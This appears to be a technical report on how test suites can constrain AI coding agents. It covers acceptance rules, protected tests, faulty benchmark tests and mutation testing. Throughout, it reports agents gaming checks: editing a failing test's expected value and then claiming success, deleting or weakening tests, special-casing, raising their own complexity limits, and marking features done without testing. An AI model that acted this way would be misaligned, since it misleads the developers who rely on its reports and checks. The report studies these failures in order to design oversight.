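The HTML standard defines the right structure even for badly written pages, so the agent didn't have to guess what a parser should do with a missing tag. If a change to one rule broke another, the suite could reveal it at once. But tests that compare page structures can't measure how fast a parser is or how convenient it is for other programmers to use, so someone still has to judge those qualities separately.

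### When the agent writes the checks too

For TinyMonOS, Monperrus gave one agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, an empty folder and asked for a small operating system. The agent wrote about 5,200 lines, including a file system, two programming languages and later a game. Monperrus then asked for an assembler, a C compiler and a linker, so that the system could be built without a human-written compiler. These tools took another 6,400 lines. The agent spent 35 minutes on the first version of the system and 6.2 hours on the build tools. Monperrus wrote no code, and half of the 28 prompts were nudges such as "go" or "proceed".

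No existing suite covered this work, so the agent wrote its own tests, but many of them relied on something outside its control. It used three kinds of oracle:

- **Expected output.** The agent started the whole system in an emulator, typed commands, and compared the text that came back with what it should be.
- **A reference program.** While the established tools were still available, the agent compared its linker's output with theirs, byte for byte. It also rewrote the operating system for its own compiler while still building it with GCC, so that any new failure had to come from the rewrite.
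- **Self-compilation.** GCC built the first version of the new tools, which built a second version of themselves, which built a third. The second and third had to be identical.

The last check needs no expected values or reference, but a compiler can pass it and still mistranslate kinds of code that its own source doesn't use. Starting the operating system with the new tools covered part of this gap.

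Monperrus had other agents search the complete record of the session for defects. They found 113 in the system and its tools, all of which the agent had fixed.

| How the defect first came to light | Defects |
|---|---|
| An error while building the system | 40 |
| The agent reading its own code | 34 |
| A check that started the whole system or compared versions of the tools | 18 |
| A test of the assembler, compiler or linker | 11 |
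| Running the program by hand | 6 |
| Looking at a screenshot | 4 |

Tests and similar checks first revealed only about a quarter of the defects. The agent found more by reading code, but usually while investigating a nearby failure, so its starting point often came from a test.

Forty-five of the defects caused no error message. For example, the compiler misread the code for the backspace character as the letter "b". Whenever someone typed "b", the system deleted a character, so the command `build` appeared as `uild`. Nothing crashed, and the agent noticed only because a test compared the on-screen text with the typed text. Another defect made the system read too much data from the disk at once, which corrupted the file system.

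Tests of the whole system also caught mistakes that smaller tests missed. One assembler instruction produced wrong values, but the agent had not thought to include it in its assembler tests. The program that starts the operating system needed that instruction, so the machine failed to start.

### Defects in the tests themselves

The agents that searched the record also found 12 defects in TinyMonOS's checks. Some checks could not fail. One test had no expected result, so the test program skipped it. Another wrote numbers to a list and read them back using the same wrong formula, so the two errors cancelled out. The agent discovered the wrong formula only when a program had to read a list that Linux had written, and never strengthened the test.

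The most misleading checks were commands the agent improvised. Some printed a success message such as "IDENTICAL" even though an earlier step had failed, and the agent then looked for the problem in the wrong place. It noticed the mistake when it saw an error directly above a success message. After that, it ran each step separately and checked whether it had succeeded.

Other checks reported failures in a system that was working. One script connected to the emulator too late to receive the message that the system had started, so it timed out. Another used the wrong screen size, which distorted its recordings, and the agent's first fix made the recorder reject every image. An agent that trusted these results completely could have changed correct code.

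The automated tests did not cover some problems. Monperrus started the finished system in the normal way and typed, but nothing appeared. The agent had to look at screenshots to find four defects in the game's graphics, because the tests read only text. When it played the game, it also found a fault in its compiler's arithmetic that produced absurd damage scores.

These tests helped the agent much more than self-tests did in FEATUREARC, where a pass was almost uninformative. The emulator, GCC and Linux are probably the reason, since an agent that misunderstands how the emulated processor works can't get a machine to start. The expected results were also often obvious, such as seeing a word after typing it. No hidden suite graded the finished system, so the 113 defects include only those the agent found.

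### What published successes leave out

TinyMonOS is unusual because Monperrus published the whole session. The project's commit history mentions only 59 of the 113 defects, so a researcher with only that history would have missed nearly half of them. Accounts of other large builds come mostly from blog posts, whose authors decide which problems to mention.

People also have less reason to write about a build that failed. Suppose 50 teams ask agents to rewrite a program against a strong test suite, and the five that succeed each publish a post. Readers see five successes and no failures, although the success rate is only 10%. Monperrus says that one session with one model shows that the result is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

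We also can't tell from a success alone how much the tests contributed. That would require giving the same agent the same job without them. Ma and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with their Angular table, but there is no such comparison for the C compiler, JustHTML or TinyMonOS. A newer model might have managed some of the work with weaker checks.

Compilers and HTML parsers follow public standards, and Linux and existing web pages provide plenty of realistic test inputs. Most software, like the online shop's, has rules that only its owners know, so an agent's success on 9,200 HTML tests is weak evidence that it would maintain the shop's checkout well.

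## How should a trusted suite limit an agent's edits?

An agent can run a test suite, see a failure, and still report that its work is done. It can also edit the failing test. A team that trusts its suite can prevent both by having a separate program run the original tests on a clean copy of the agent's code and reject any change that breaks a protected test. Experiments support some parts of this procedure, but for other parts the best evidence is developers' reports from their own projects.

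### An acceptance rule

The rule uses the authoritative suite and a few new tests for the requested behaviour. For each change, the program and the agent go through these steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the program runs all the tests on the current code and records each result. The new tests should fail.
2. The agent edits the code and runs whatever tests it likes.
3. The program applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the starting code and restores the original test files.
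4. The program runs all the tests on that copy. It accepts the change only if every new test and every protected old test passes. A test that didn't run counts as a failure.
5. If the change fails, the program sends the agent the names and error messages of the failing tests. After a fixed number of attempts, it undoes the change and alerts a person.
6. If the change passes, the new tests join the protected ones.

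In the notation for fail-to-pass tests, let *K* be the protected tests, *N* the new ones, *R* the starting code and *X* the agent's change without its edits to test files. The program accepts *X* if

exec(*s*, *R* ∘ *X*) = P for every test *s* in *K* ∪ *N*

and *K* then grows to *K* ∪ *N*.

*K* should keep every test that has ever passed until a person retires it. If it kept only the tests that pass in the latest baseline run, a test broken by an urgent fix merged by hand would drop off the list at the next baseline, and no later agent would have to repair it. If a test in *K* fails at the baseline, the program should report this before any new work begins. In SWE-Maintain, nobody told agents about the failures they had inherited, and the agents almost never repaired them.

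### Two edits to the delivery function

Suppose the shop's owner wants free delivery for members. A developer adds the test `shipping(20, member=True) == 0` to the two existing ones.

One agent adds a `member` parameter that defaults to `True`, so the function treats every customer as a member unless the calling code specifies otherwise. The old test `shipping(20) == 5` now fails. The agent changes the expected value to 0, reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass. The program restores the original test file, runs the tests, and returns the name of the one that fails. The agent then changes the default to `False`, and the program accepts the change.

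Another agent gets the default right, but while rewriting the line it turns `total >= 50` into `total > 50`.

| Test | Before the edit | Wrong default | `>` instead of `>=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping(20) == 5` | pass | fail | pass |
| `shipping(80) == 0` | pass | pass | pass |
| `shipping(20, member=True) == 0` | fail | pass | pass |
| Decision | | reject | accept |

The program accepts the second edit, and non-members who order for exactly 50 now pay 5. The procedure can only catch changes that the tests check for, and no test checks an order of 50.

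### Who writes the new tests

If the agent writes the new tests itself, it can build the same misreading into both the tests and the code. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) measured how much the source of the tests matters. Their system divides the work among several agents with limited tools. One reads the project and the failing tests and proposes a change, but cannot edit files or run commands. If tests still fail, a separate agent examines each one in a debugger and reports the cause. The first agent then proposes a new change to the original code, so failed changes don't accumulate.

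The system solved 94.3% of the tasks it attempted in SWE-bench Verified when it had the developers' tests, and 68.0% when a model wrote the tests from the bug report. In tasks where all the model's tests were valid fail-to-pass tests, the system solved 93.3%. Han and colleagues conclude that writing the right tests is now harder for models than passing them.

The 94.3% may be too high, because the agents could see the tests that graded them, and SWE-bench's tests accept many wrong changes. The researchers also couldn't run 45 of the 500 tasks, and counting those as failures would lower the result to about 86%. For the 93.3%, the developers' tests stayed hidden from the agents, but tasks for which a model can write valid tests are probably easier. Poor tests also made the system more expensive to run. It spent an average of $1.01 per task with the developers' tests and $4.12 with its own,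 including $2.83 on trying to pass them.

Even with good tests, results depended on the agent system. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, Han and colleagues adapted four other agent systems for comparison and gave them the same tests and model (GPT-4.1) as TDFlow. Those systems solved between 47.8% and 61.0% of the tasks, while TDFlow solved 88.8%.

A team can also divide the work between two agents. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, suggests having one session write the tests and another write code to pass them. The second session can't fit the tests to its code, but both may misread the request in the same way, so a person should still check the expected values. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend deciding what will count as evidence before anyone has a finished change they want to accept.

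Another Anthropic project used a second agent to judge qualities that ordinary tests don't cover well. The two agents agreed on criteria before each stage of work (27 for one stage), and the judge then clicked through the running application. In a comparison on one request, for a program that makes video games, the full system produced a playable game, while a single agent produced one that didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost over 20 times as much and also included a planning agent, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the judge. In early runs, the judge found real faults but then decided they were minor and approved the work. Its verdicts seemed reasonable only after several rewrites of its instructions.

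### Protecting the tests

The simplest way to protect a test suite is to tell the agent what it may not edit. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a set-up for projects that take many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. In the first session, an agent expands the user's request into a list of features, over 200 of them for a copy of the company's chat website. Each entry has steps for testing the feature and a field, `passes`, that starts as false. Later agents may change only that field. Their instructions include the words "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", which also appear in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. The team stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the models were less likely to overwrite it than a plain text document.

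This list keeps an agent from forgetting features or declaring the project finished too early. But one agent writes the expectations and another decides when to set `passes` to true, so the list is not an authoritative suite. Anthropic found that agents marked features as complete without testing them properly, but did much better when given a browser and instructions to test as a user would. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) points out that Anthropic gave no measurements. Under the acceptance rule, a separate program would set `passes`.

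A strict ban is also a problem because some tests are wrong. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* recommends replacing some strongly worded rules with the model's own judgement, because they weren't right in every case. Restoring the original tests before the deciding run makes a ban less necessary. An agent may then change a test as an experiment or a proposal, but its version doesn't count until a person approves it.

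Technical barriers are more reliable than instructions. Claude Code can run a script, called a hook, at fixed points in the agent's work, for example to block writes to a folder. Anthropic says hooks always run, while written instructions are only advisory. TDFlow rejects any change to the test folders, but three programmers who read the records of all 800 runs with developers' tests still found seven cases of cheating. Similarly, read-only files in ImpossibleBench prevented edits to the tests but not special-casing.

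The protection has to cover everything that affects the suite's result, including the script that runs it, shared test data, and settings that list tests to skip. When Alonso and colleagues let an agent improve their own software in a loop, they made the evaluation script read-only and used a digital fingerprint to detect changes to it.

Limits are weaker when the agent is allowed to adjust them. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), published on Martin Fowler's website, describes a developer's experience of rebuilding an internal web application with agents. Automatic checks limited the length and complexity of functions, but the agent could raise a limit slightly if it judged a rewrite unnecessary. It often raised the complexity limit, although it suggested good rewrites when the developer pressed it. That was the only limit whose error message didn't include an instruction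 to treat increases as an exception. This is one developer's experience, but it is a reason to prevent an agent from changing the limits that determine whether its work is accepted.

Hiding the whole suite would make special-casing harder, but agents would lose the guidance of visible tests. A reasonable compromise is to show agents the accumulated tests and hide some of the new ones.

### Telling the agent which tests are at risk

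A large suite may take too long to run after every small edit, so an agent needs to know which tests to run while it works. Alonso and colleagues built TDAD, the tool behind the file of at-risk tests, for this purpose. It reads a Python project without running it and records which functions call each other, which files import each other, and which tests belong to which code. It matches `test_foo.py` with `foo.py`, for example. It then scores each test that might be affected by a change:

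score = 0.7 × (weight for the type of link) + 0.3 × (confidence in the link)

A test that calls the changed function directly has a weight of 0.95 and a confidence of 1, which gives a score of 0.965. A test that reaches the function through other functions has a weight of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.56, which gives a score of about 0.66. In the shop, a test of `shipping` would therefore rank above a test of the checkout page that calls it. The tool selects at most 50 tests by default. The agent receives only a text file that pairs source files with test files, and 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

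In the trial on 100 tasks, agents broke far fewer old tests with this file. But a few tasks account for nearly all of that improvement, as they did for the apparent harm from test-first instructions. The paper lists five tasks with especially severe damage, so readers can recalculate the results without them.

| Measure | Default instructions | Test-first instructions | Test-first instructions and file |
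|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted, of 100 tasks | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Changes that broke at least one old test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Old tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Old tests broken, without the five tasks | 156 | 112 | 143 |
| Share of old tests broken, without the five tasks | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Agents with the file broke 407 fewer tests than agents with the default instructions, but 310 of those come from one task, where the default agent broke all 322 old tests and the agent with the file broke 12. Another 84 come from two tasks where the agent with the file submitted nothing. The remaining 95 tasks account for only 13.

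Dropping the worst cases doesn't give a fair estimate of the tool's value, since preventing them is part of its purpose. But an advantage that depends on so few tasks could easily be due to chance, and the researchers ran no significance tests. The acceptance rule would also have rejected the change that broke all 322 tests, whatever instructions the agent had. The trial therefore doesn't show that a list of tests at risk reduces regressions.

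In a second trial of 25 tasks with a different small model, agents solved eight with the tool and six without it, and broke no old tests in either condition. The difference is also too small to show whether the tool helps.

Running only some of the tests still makes sense for quick checks during the work. It is less suitable for the final decision, because a tool that only reads the code can miss functions that a program selects while running. SWE-bench, which runs only some of a project's test files, has accepted patches that fail the developers' other tests. The program that accepts changes should therefore run the whole suite first.

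Running a random sample of the tests also saves time. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a fast mode that ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could compare results before and after an edit, but different agents had different samples. Sampling is good at finding widespread damage but not small faults. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of ten broken tests, but only a 10% chance of including the broken test if there is just one.

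### When to run the suite

Running the tests at the start of a session shows whether the program already has defects. In Anthropic's set-up for long projects, each agent starts the application and tries its basic functions before adding a feature, so it can repair existing damage first. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), from OpenAI, also describes agents that begin by checking the current state of the code.

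The recorded baseline also shows which failures are old. In FEATUREARC, agents usually dismissed failing tests as unrelated or already broken, and seldom checked. Under the acceptance rule, a failure counts as old only if the baseline shows that the test failed before the edit. Even then, a person must approve leaving a protected test broken. The baseline has to come from the last accepted version, because an agent's unfinished work may already contain mistakes.

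The agent can run fast checks while it works, and the complete suite can run once it submits its change. The application in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* follows this pattern, running the same automatic checks beside the agent and then again on clean machines after its change is combined with others. The second run can catch faults that depend on something left on the agent's machine, or on a combination of changes that each worked alone.

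Waiting longer between test runs saves computing time. Suppose a suite takes an hour, and an agent makes eight edits a day, each with a 10% chance of breaking something. Running the suite after every edit takes eight hours a day, while a single evening run takes one hour and finds a failure on 57% of days. If one edit caused the failure, three more runs can locate it by repeatedly halving the range, so the average is about 2.7 hours a day. But by then, later edits may depend on the broken one, and agents in BOBA-Bench made more mistakes when they built on a failed request.

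### What to do after a failure

The program should return the names of the failing tests, since this helped agents more than a bare rejection. Carlini kept the test output to a few lines because thousands would have filled the model's context window. He saved the details in a file, with each error and its reason on one line so that an agent could search for them.

Agents also need a limit on attempts, because each retry gives a wrong change another chance to pass. Claude Code's "Stop hook" keeps an agent working until a check passes, but according to Anthropic, the agent's turn ends after eight consecutive blocks even if the check still fails. A team that treats the end of a turn as proof of success would then accept broken code, so the code has to pass a separate check before it is merged.

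When the attempts run out, the program can undo the change. In Alonso and colleagues' improvement loop, an agent made one change to the tool in each of 15 rounds, and the loop automatically reversed it if the tool's own tests failed or its benchmark score fell. The loop kept four changes and reversed eleven. The reported success rate rose from 12% to 60%, but the two figures may come from different sets of tasks, because the later evaluations used only ten tasks and a score of 12% is impossible on ten tasks.

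The project's version history is the safest way to undo a change. Claude Code also saves checkpoints, but Anthropic warns that they don't include changes made through commands.

### How published practice compares

The published set-ups differ most in who writes the tests and whether a failure blocks the change.

| Source | Who writes the tests | What happens when a check fails | Kind of evidence |
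|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, long projects | An agent, in the first session | The agent should fix the fault before new work | Experience |
| Carlini | Mostly existing compiler suites, plus checks that Carlini designed | The shared project blocks the change | Experience |
| Lopopolo | Agents | Few checks block a change; agents correct faults later | Experience |
| *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* | Agents, with little review | The agent gets the error and corrects itself | Experience |
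| Han and colleagues | Developers, or a model | The system tries again from the original code | Measured |
| Alonso and colleagues | Developers | The agent should repair the tests it broke | Measured, with few tasks behind the difference |

Carlini added a blocking check late in the project, after the agents had begun to break existing features whenever they added new ones. It was meant to keep such changes out of the shared code, but Carlini reports that new features and fixes still frequently broke things as the compiler neared the limits of the model's ability. Carlini gives no counts of breakages before and after the check, so we can't tell how much it helped.

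Lopopolo's team made the opposite choice, letting few checks block a change and not requiring human review. Over five months, agents wrote about a million lines of code for an internal product, including all the tests, and merged roughly 1,500 changes. Lopopolo argues that agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so waiting is worse than correcting a mistake later. Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible with fewer changes.

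This argument depends on someone finding mistakes soon. The team had agents that could operate the application and read its logs, other agents that regularly looked for poor code, and hundreds of internal users. Even so, the engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up after the agents. The article gives no defect rate. In BOBA-Bench, where agents had no such support, most broken tests stayed broken. A small shop that takes payments would have more to lose from a mistake and fewer people to notice it.

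### What a strict rule costs

Run time is the most obvious drawback, but tests that sometimes fail at random can do more harm. Suppose a suite has 500 tests, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing at random. A correct change then passes the suite only 61% of the time. If the program reruns each failing test once and accepts a pass, it wrongly rejects only about one in 2,000 correct changes.

Reruns also hide real faults that appear only sometimes. If an agent's change makes a test fail half the time, the program accepts it in 50% of cases without a rerun and in 75% with one. Lopopolo's team often reran unreliable tests instead of blocking the change. Running a suspicious test many times on both the old and the new code would be safer. If it fails about equally often on both, the change probably didn't cause the failures.

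A strict rule also blocks some correct work. A test may require a particular function name, or behaviour that the owner no longer wants. Developers' accepted fixes sometimes make existing tests fail, and the rule would stop every such fix until somebody approved an exception. TDFlow has no way to make exceptions, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps trying to pass an impossible test until it reaches its limit. Anthropic suggests telling agents to report an incorrect test instead of working around it, and the program needs a way to pass that report to a person.

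Finally, whatever the tests measure will shape the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the source code of Carlini's compiler. The review concluded that several design choices served to pass the tests instead of solving the general problem, and that the compiler would do poorly on programs outside its test suites. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with Carlini's results. The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites and could build many real programs, though not all.

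The same problem occurs with style rules. In *Maintainability sensors for coding agents*, length limits led the agent to split the interface into ever smaller parts, many of which then had to pass long lists of settings to one another. The code met the limits, but some of its complexity had only moved to where no rule measured it.

Broader tests can reduce this pull. After Carlini's agents had passed 99% of the compiler tests, each worked on compiling a real program, such as the database SQLite. These programs were written for purposes other than testing a compiler, so the agents had to handle uses of C that the test writers had not thought of.

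## When should a test be changed instead of the code?

A rule that rejects every code change that fails a test will reject correct changes when the test is wrong. Audits from 2026 suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of the tasks in two widely used benchmarks have tests that can fail a correct solution. But an agent allowed to change tests on its own can get any code change accepted. A promising compromise is to have the agent propose test changes and someone else approve them. Researchers have tried parts of this procedure but not the whole.

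### Four reasons a correct change can fail a test

A test's expected value may be wrong. In the shop, an agent that finds `total > 50` in the code might add the test `shipping(50) == 5`. When someone later restores `>=`, the function correctly returns 0 and the test fails. Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often models write tests that protect a fault in this way. They also simulated a project that keeps accepting such tests, by combining the faults from many changes in one codebase. At the end of the simulation, tests still protected 83% to 92% of the faults, and the developers' own suites detected only 14% to 30%.

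A test may also accept only one of several valid solutions. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The request was to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers had declared. The test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the request, so a working solution with a different name fails. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a similar case in Django, where a date field crashed if a user entered a huge year. The test requires the repaired field to return "0-0-0". Returning what the user typed, as the field already did for other invalid dates, would also stop the crash but fail the test.

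Requirements also change. If the shop raises its free-delivery threshold to 60, `shipping(50) == 0` becomes wrong. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that attributed about a fifth of failures to broken tests. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jsoup, a library that reads web pages. Its developers changed how one function indents its output, and tests in several parts of the project failed because they expected the old layout. Another test should have failed but didn't, because it removed all line breaks before comparing the output.

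Finally, a flaky test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed. For example, a test might place an order and look for a confirmation one second later, which fails if a busy computer takes longer. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects to flaky tests. Agents may add to the problem. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky at a rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for human-written ones, although a flag marks only a risk. The agents' tests more often used random values or files without isolating them.

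The harm in making code pass a wrong test depends on what is wrong with the test. An agent that can see the pylint test can simply name its function `get_annotation`, which does the project almost no harm. Changing code to match a mistaken or outdated expected value makes the program wrong. With a flaky test, the agent may keep editing correct code until the test happens to pass, and then credit its last edit.

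### Faulty tests in trusted benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude unfair tests. Three engineers had reviewed each candidate task, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers had reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the task didn't mention. For instance, one task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

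These 138 tasks were the most likely to have faults, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of all 500, and the other 362 may include more.

Wrong tests can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning referred to the Django version that introduced it.

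In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to switch to SWE-bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI explains that developers write a pull request's tests to check one specific change, not to accept every valid solution.

Two other groups have since corrected the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026) took 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, according to Aggarwal and Hu. In 75 of the 102, the tests were too narrow, for example because they required an exact text or order that the task didn't specify. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or its environment, such as a program that misread the test results. Another 141 had tests that required something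 the instructions never stated.

Aggarwal and Hu used a cheaper method: they gave two language models each task's description and tests, and counted a task as faulty only if both models predicted that the tests would reject a reasonable correct solution. On tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method flagged 89% of the faulty ones and 4% of the sound ones.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Tasks with faults | Faults counted |
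|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 82 (59%) | Mostly tests that demand too much |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500, SWE-bench Verified | 117 (23%) | Tests that demand too much |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731, SWE-bench Pro | 258 (35%) | Tests that demand too much |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731, SWE-bench Pro | 200 (27%) by agents, 249 (34%) by engineers | Unfair tests, unclear or misleading tasks, weak tests |
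| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | Publicly reported faults among 731, SWE-bench Pro | 102 revised (14% of 731) | Mostly narrow tests |
| Dan and colleagues | 731, SWE-bench Pro | 480 (66%) | Any fault, including grading software |

To check whether they had flagged the right tests in SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of new behaviour, and 61% now passed. Some of the patches that passed may still be wrong, because looser tests also accept more mistakes.

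Narrow tests are probably less common in an ordinary project's suite than in these benchmarks. The project's old tests already pass on the current code, so they use names that exist, and the agent can usually read them. Outdated tests are probably more common, because a project's requirements keep changing while each benchmark task stays fixed.

### The case for a ban and the case against it

Anthropic's instructions for long projects forbid agents to remove or edit tests because, as ZenML quotes them, doing so "could lead to missing or buggy functionality". A stronger argument is that an agent that can edit its own check can always pass it. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that repaired user-interface tests without an outside definition of correct behaviour. Some weakened assertions, and others got a passing result by deleting a test.

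An agent can also change a test because it judges the test to be wrong. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, reports that an agent rejected and rewrote tests seven times in a single build. In one case the agent seems to have been right, because a test meant to reproduce a timing fault never created the conditions for it. But Zilberfeld usually checks only whether the tests pass, and found this case by asking Claude to search the logs. The agent had written these tests itself. In a trusted suite, an unnoticed rewrite could remove a requirement that someone chose deliberately.

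The argument against banning test edits is that changing code to pass a wrong test damages correct code, as happened with the two outdated tests in BOBA-Bench. A ban also prevents work that developers do routinely. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites a 2012 study of six Java programs, which found that developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the tested code no longer existed.

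Agents update tests fairly well, but not well enough to work unsupervised. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), the best agents updated tests correctly for a given code change about 75% of the time. A correct update had to fail on the old code and pass on the new. Shang and colleagues had agents find the affected tests themselves, and the agents scored between 45.7% and 49.4% on a measure that combines how many affected tests they found with how many of their choices were right. They did worst, at about 36%, on tests that still passed but didn't check the new behaviour, because they relied on test failures to find what needed updating.

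Suppose that 100 tests fail while an agent works, and 20 of them are outdated. If the agent may not edit tests, all 20 can block or damage a correct change. If it may edit them freely and misjudges one in ten, it corrects 18 of the outdated tests but also rewrites 8 of the 80 correct ones to fit wrong code. If it can only propose edits, a reviewer receives 26 proposals. A reviewer who approves the 18 good ones and rejects 6 of the 8 bad ones lets through two wrong edits, instead of the eight that would result from free editing or from approving every proposal.

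### Proposing a test change

An agent that thinks a test is wrong would leave it unchanged and submit a proposal containing the failing result, the suggested edit and a reason. The reason should rest on evidence the reviewer can check without trusting the agent.

| Problem with the test | Evidence in the proposal | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken expected value | The requirement that implies a different value | Correct the value |
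| Only one of several valid solutions passes | A second valid solution, and the requirement that allows it | Loosen the test or clarify the request |
| Changed requirement | The new request | Update the test and look for others that check the old rule |
| Flaky result | Repeated runs on unchanged code | Repair the test or its environment |

The agent needs results from actual runs to tell whether a test is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that the test's code often doesn't contain enough information.

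When the shop raises its threshold to 60, the agent can quote the owner's request and propose `shipping(50) == 5`. The owner can approve that edit in seconds. An agent that had typed `total > 50` by accident might propose the same edit while the threshold is still 50, but it would have no requirement to quote, so the owner should reject the edit.

The reviewer should decide whether to approve a test edit before looking at the agent's new code. Someone who has just read a function that charges 5 may find a test expecting 5 more convincing. Reviewing the test edit separately also makes it harder to overlook one altered value among hundreds of changed lines. If the reviewer approves the edit, the program adds the new test to the protected suite and then checks the code against it.

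Sometimes the instructions should change, rather than the test or the code. Dan and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test required the name `Sample`, but agents reported `Sample.app`, which fit the instructions. No attempt passed until the instructions said to remove the `.app` extension, and then all five systems in the comparison passed.

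### Evidence for independent approval

The closest trial of this procedure is the repair of SWE-bench Pro by Dan and colleagues. Models flagged 200 tasks as faulty, and software engineers reviewed each claim, citing the lines that supported their decision. They found the claims about 45 tasks to be wrong and left those tasks unchanged. Without their review, almost a quarter of the flagged tasks would have been edited needlessly. In 26 of the 45, the model had wrongly claimed that the instructions gave away the solution, not that a test was too strict.

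When the engineers edited an instruction, a colleague who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote code from the new text. The edit stayed only if that code passed the hidden tests. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work, or about two hours per flagged task. A shop's owner would need much less time to answer a question about delivery charges.

But the engineers never changed a test to match an instruction. If the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task, because a weaker test would have changed what the benchmark measures. A shop can't remove its checkout because the checkout's tests are wrong. The models that flagged the tasks also had no changes of their own awaiting approval, whereas a coding agent that proposes changing a test would be helping its own work pass.

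Requiring a model to change a test can lead it to loosen one it would otherwise leave alone. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the tests for 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. When the model could decline to edit the tests, it declined every time. When the instructions said that the tests were fine but required it to loosen one anyway, it produced an edit that passed the automatic checks for 76 of the 79 tasks. To pass these checks, the loosened tests had to still reject the original buggy code and accept known good solutions. Even so, 29% of the patches that had previously failed now passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches that the researchers inspected missed a case related to the reported bug.

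Automatic checks are therefore not enough to approve a test change. They can confirm that a new test accepts a good solution and rejects the original bug, but not that it rejects other mistakes. A model could help screen proposed changes, since the two judges were accurate when they had both the requirements and the tests. However, they were validated on clear cases, and their error rate on borderline ones is unknown.

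Less evidence supports reviewing tests and code separately. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a test without seeing the proposed fix, and another revises the code while the test stays unchanged. This separation protects the test, but it doesn't show whether people make better decisions about a test before seeing the code.

ImpossibleBench let agents flag a task, and the results suggest that agents will report a wrong test if they can, but nobody had to approve those reports. A fuller experiment would give agents the same tasks under three conditions, in which they could not edit tests, could edit them freely, or could propose edits for approval. A minority of the tests would be wrong. The researchers would measure how much correct code the agents damaged, how many correct tests they weakened, and how long the reviews took. They would also need to measure how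 often busy reviewers approve bad proposals, because the advantage of requiring approval over free editing depends on it.

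## How can a thin suite be strengthened?

An acceptance rule protects only the behaviour that some test checks, and the shop still has no test at 50. Mutation testing can find gaps like this one. Other techniques check many inputs at once or prove that a function is right for every input. All of these techniques depend on someone knowing the right result. Agents can do much of the remaining work, but in trials from 2026 they often tested the easy parts of a program and missed the risky ones.

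### Five planted faults

Mutation testing measures a suite by breaking the code on purpose. A tool makes one small change to create a "mutant" of the program, runs the tests, and undoes the change. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. If every test passes, the mutant has survived, and the suite could miss a real mistake of the same kind.

Suppose a tool plants five faults, one at a time, in the shop's delivery function. The correct charges are 5 for an order of 20 and 0 for orders of 50 and 80.

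| Planted fault | Charge at 20 | Charge at 50 | Charge at 80 | Caught by the tests at 20 and 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 5 | 5 | 0 | no |
| `>=` becomes `<` | 0 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 50 becomes 60 | 5 | 5 | 0 | no |
| 5 becomes 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 becomes 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The two tests run every line (100% line coverage) but catch only three of the five mutants (a mutation score of 60%). The added assertion `shipping(50) == 0` catches the other two.

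The new score of 100% applies only to these five faults. If the tool had changed 50 to 40, all three tests would have passed, even though an order of 45 would now get free delivery. A test with an order of 49 would catch that fault.

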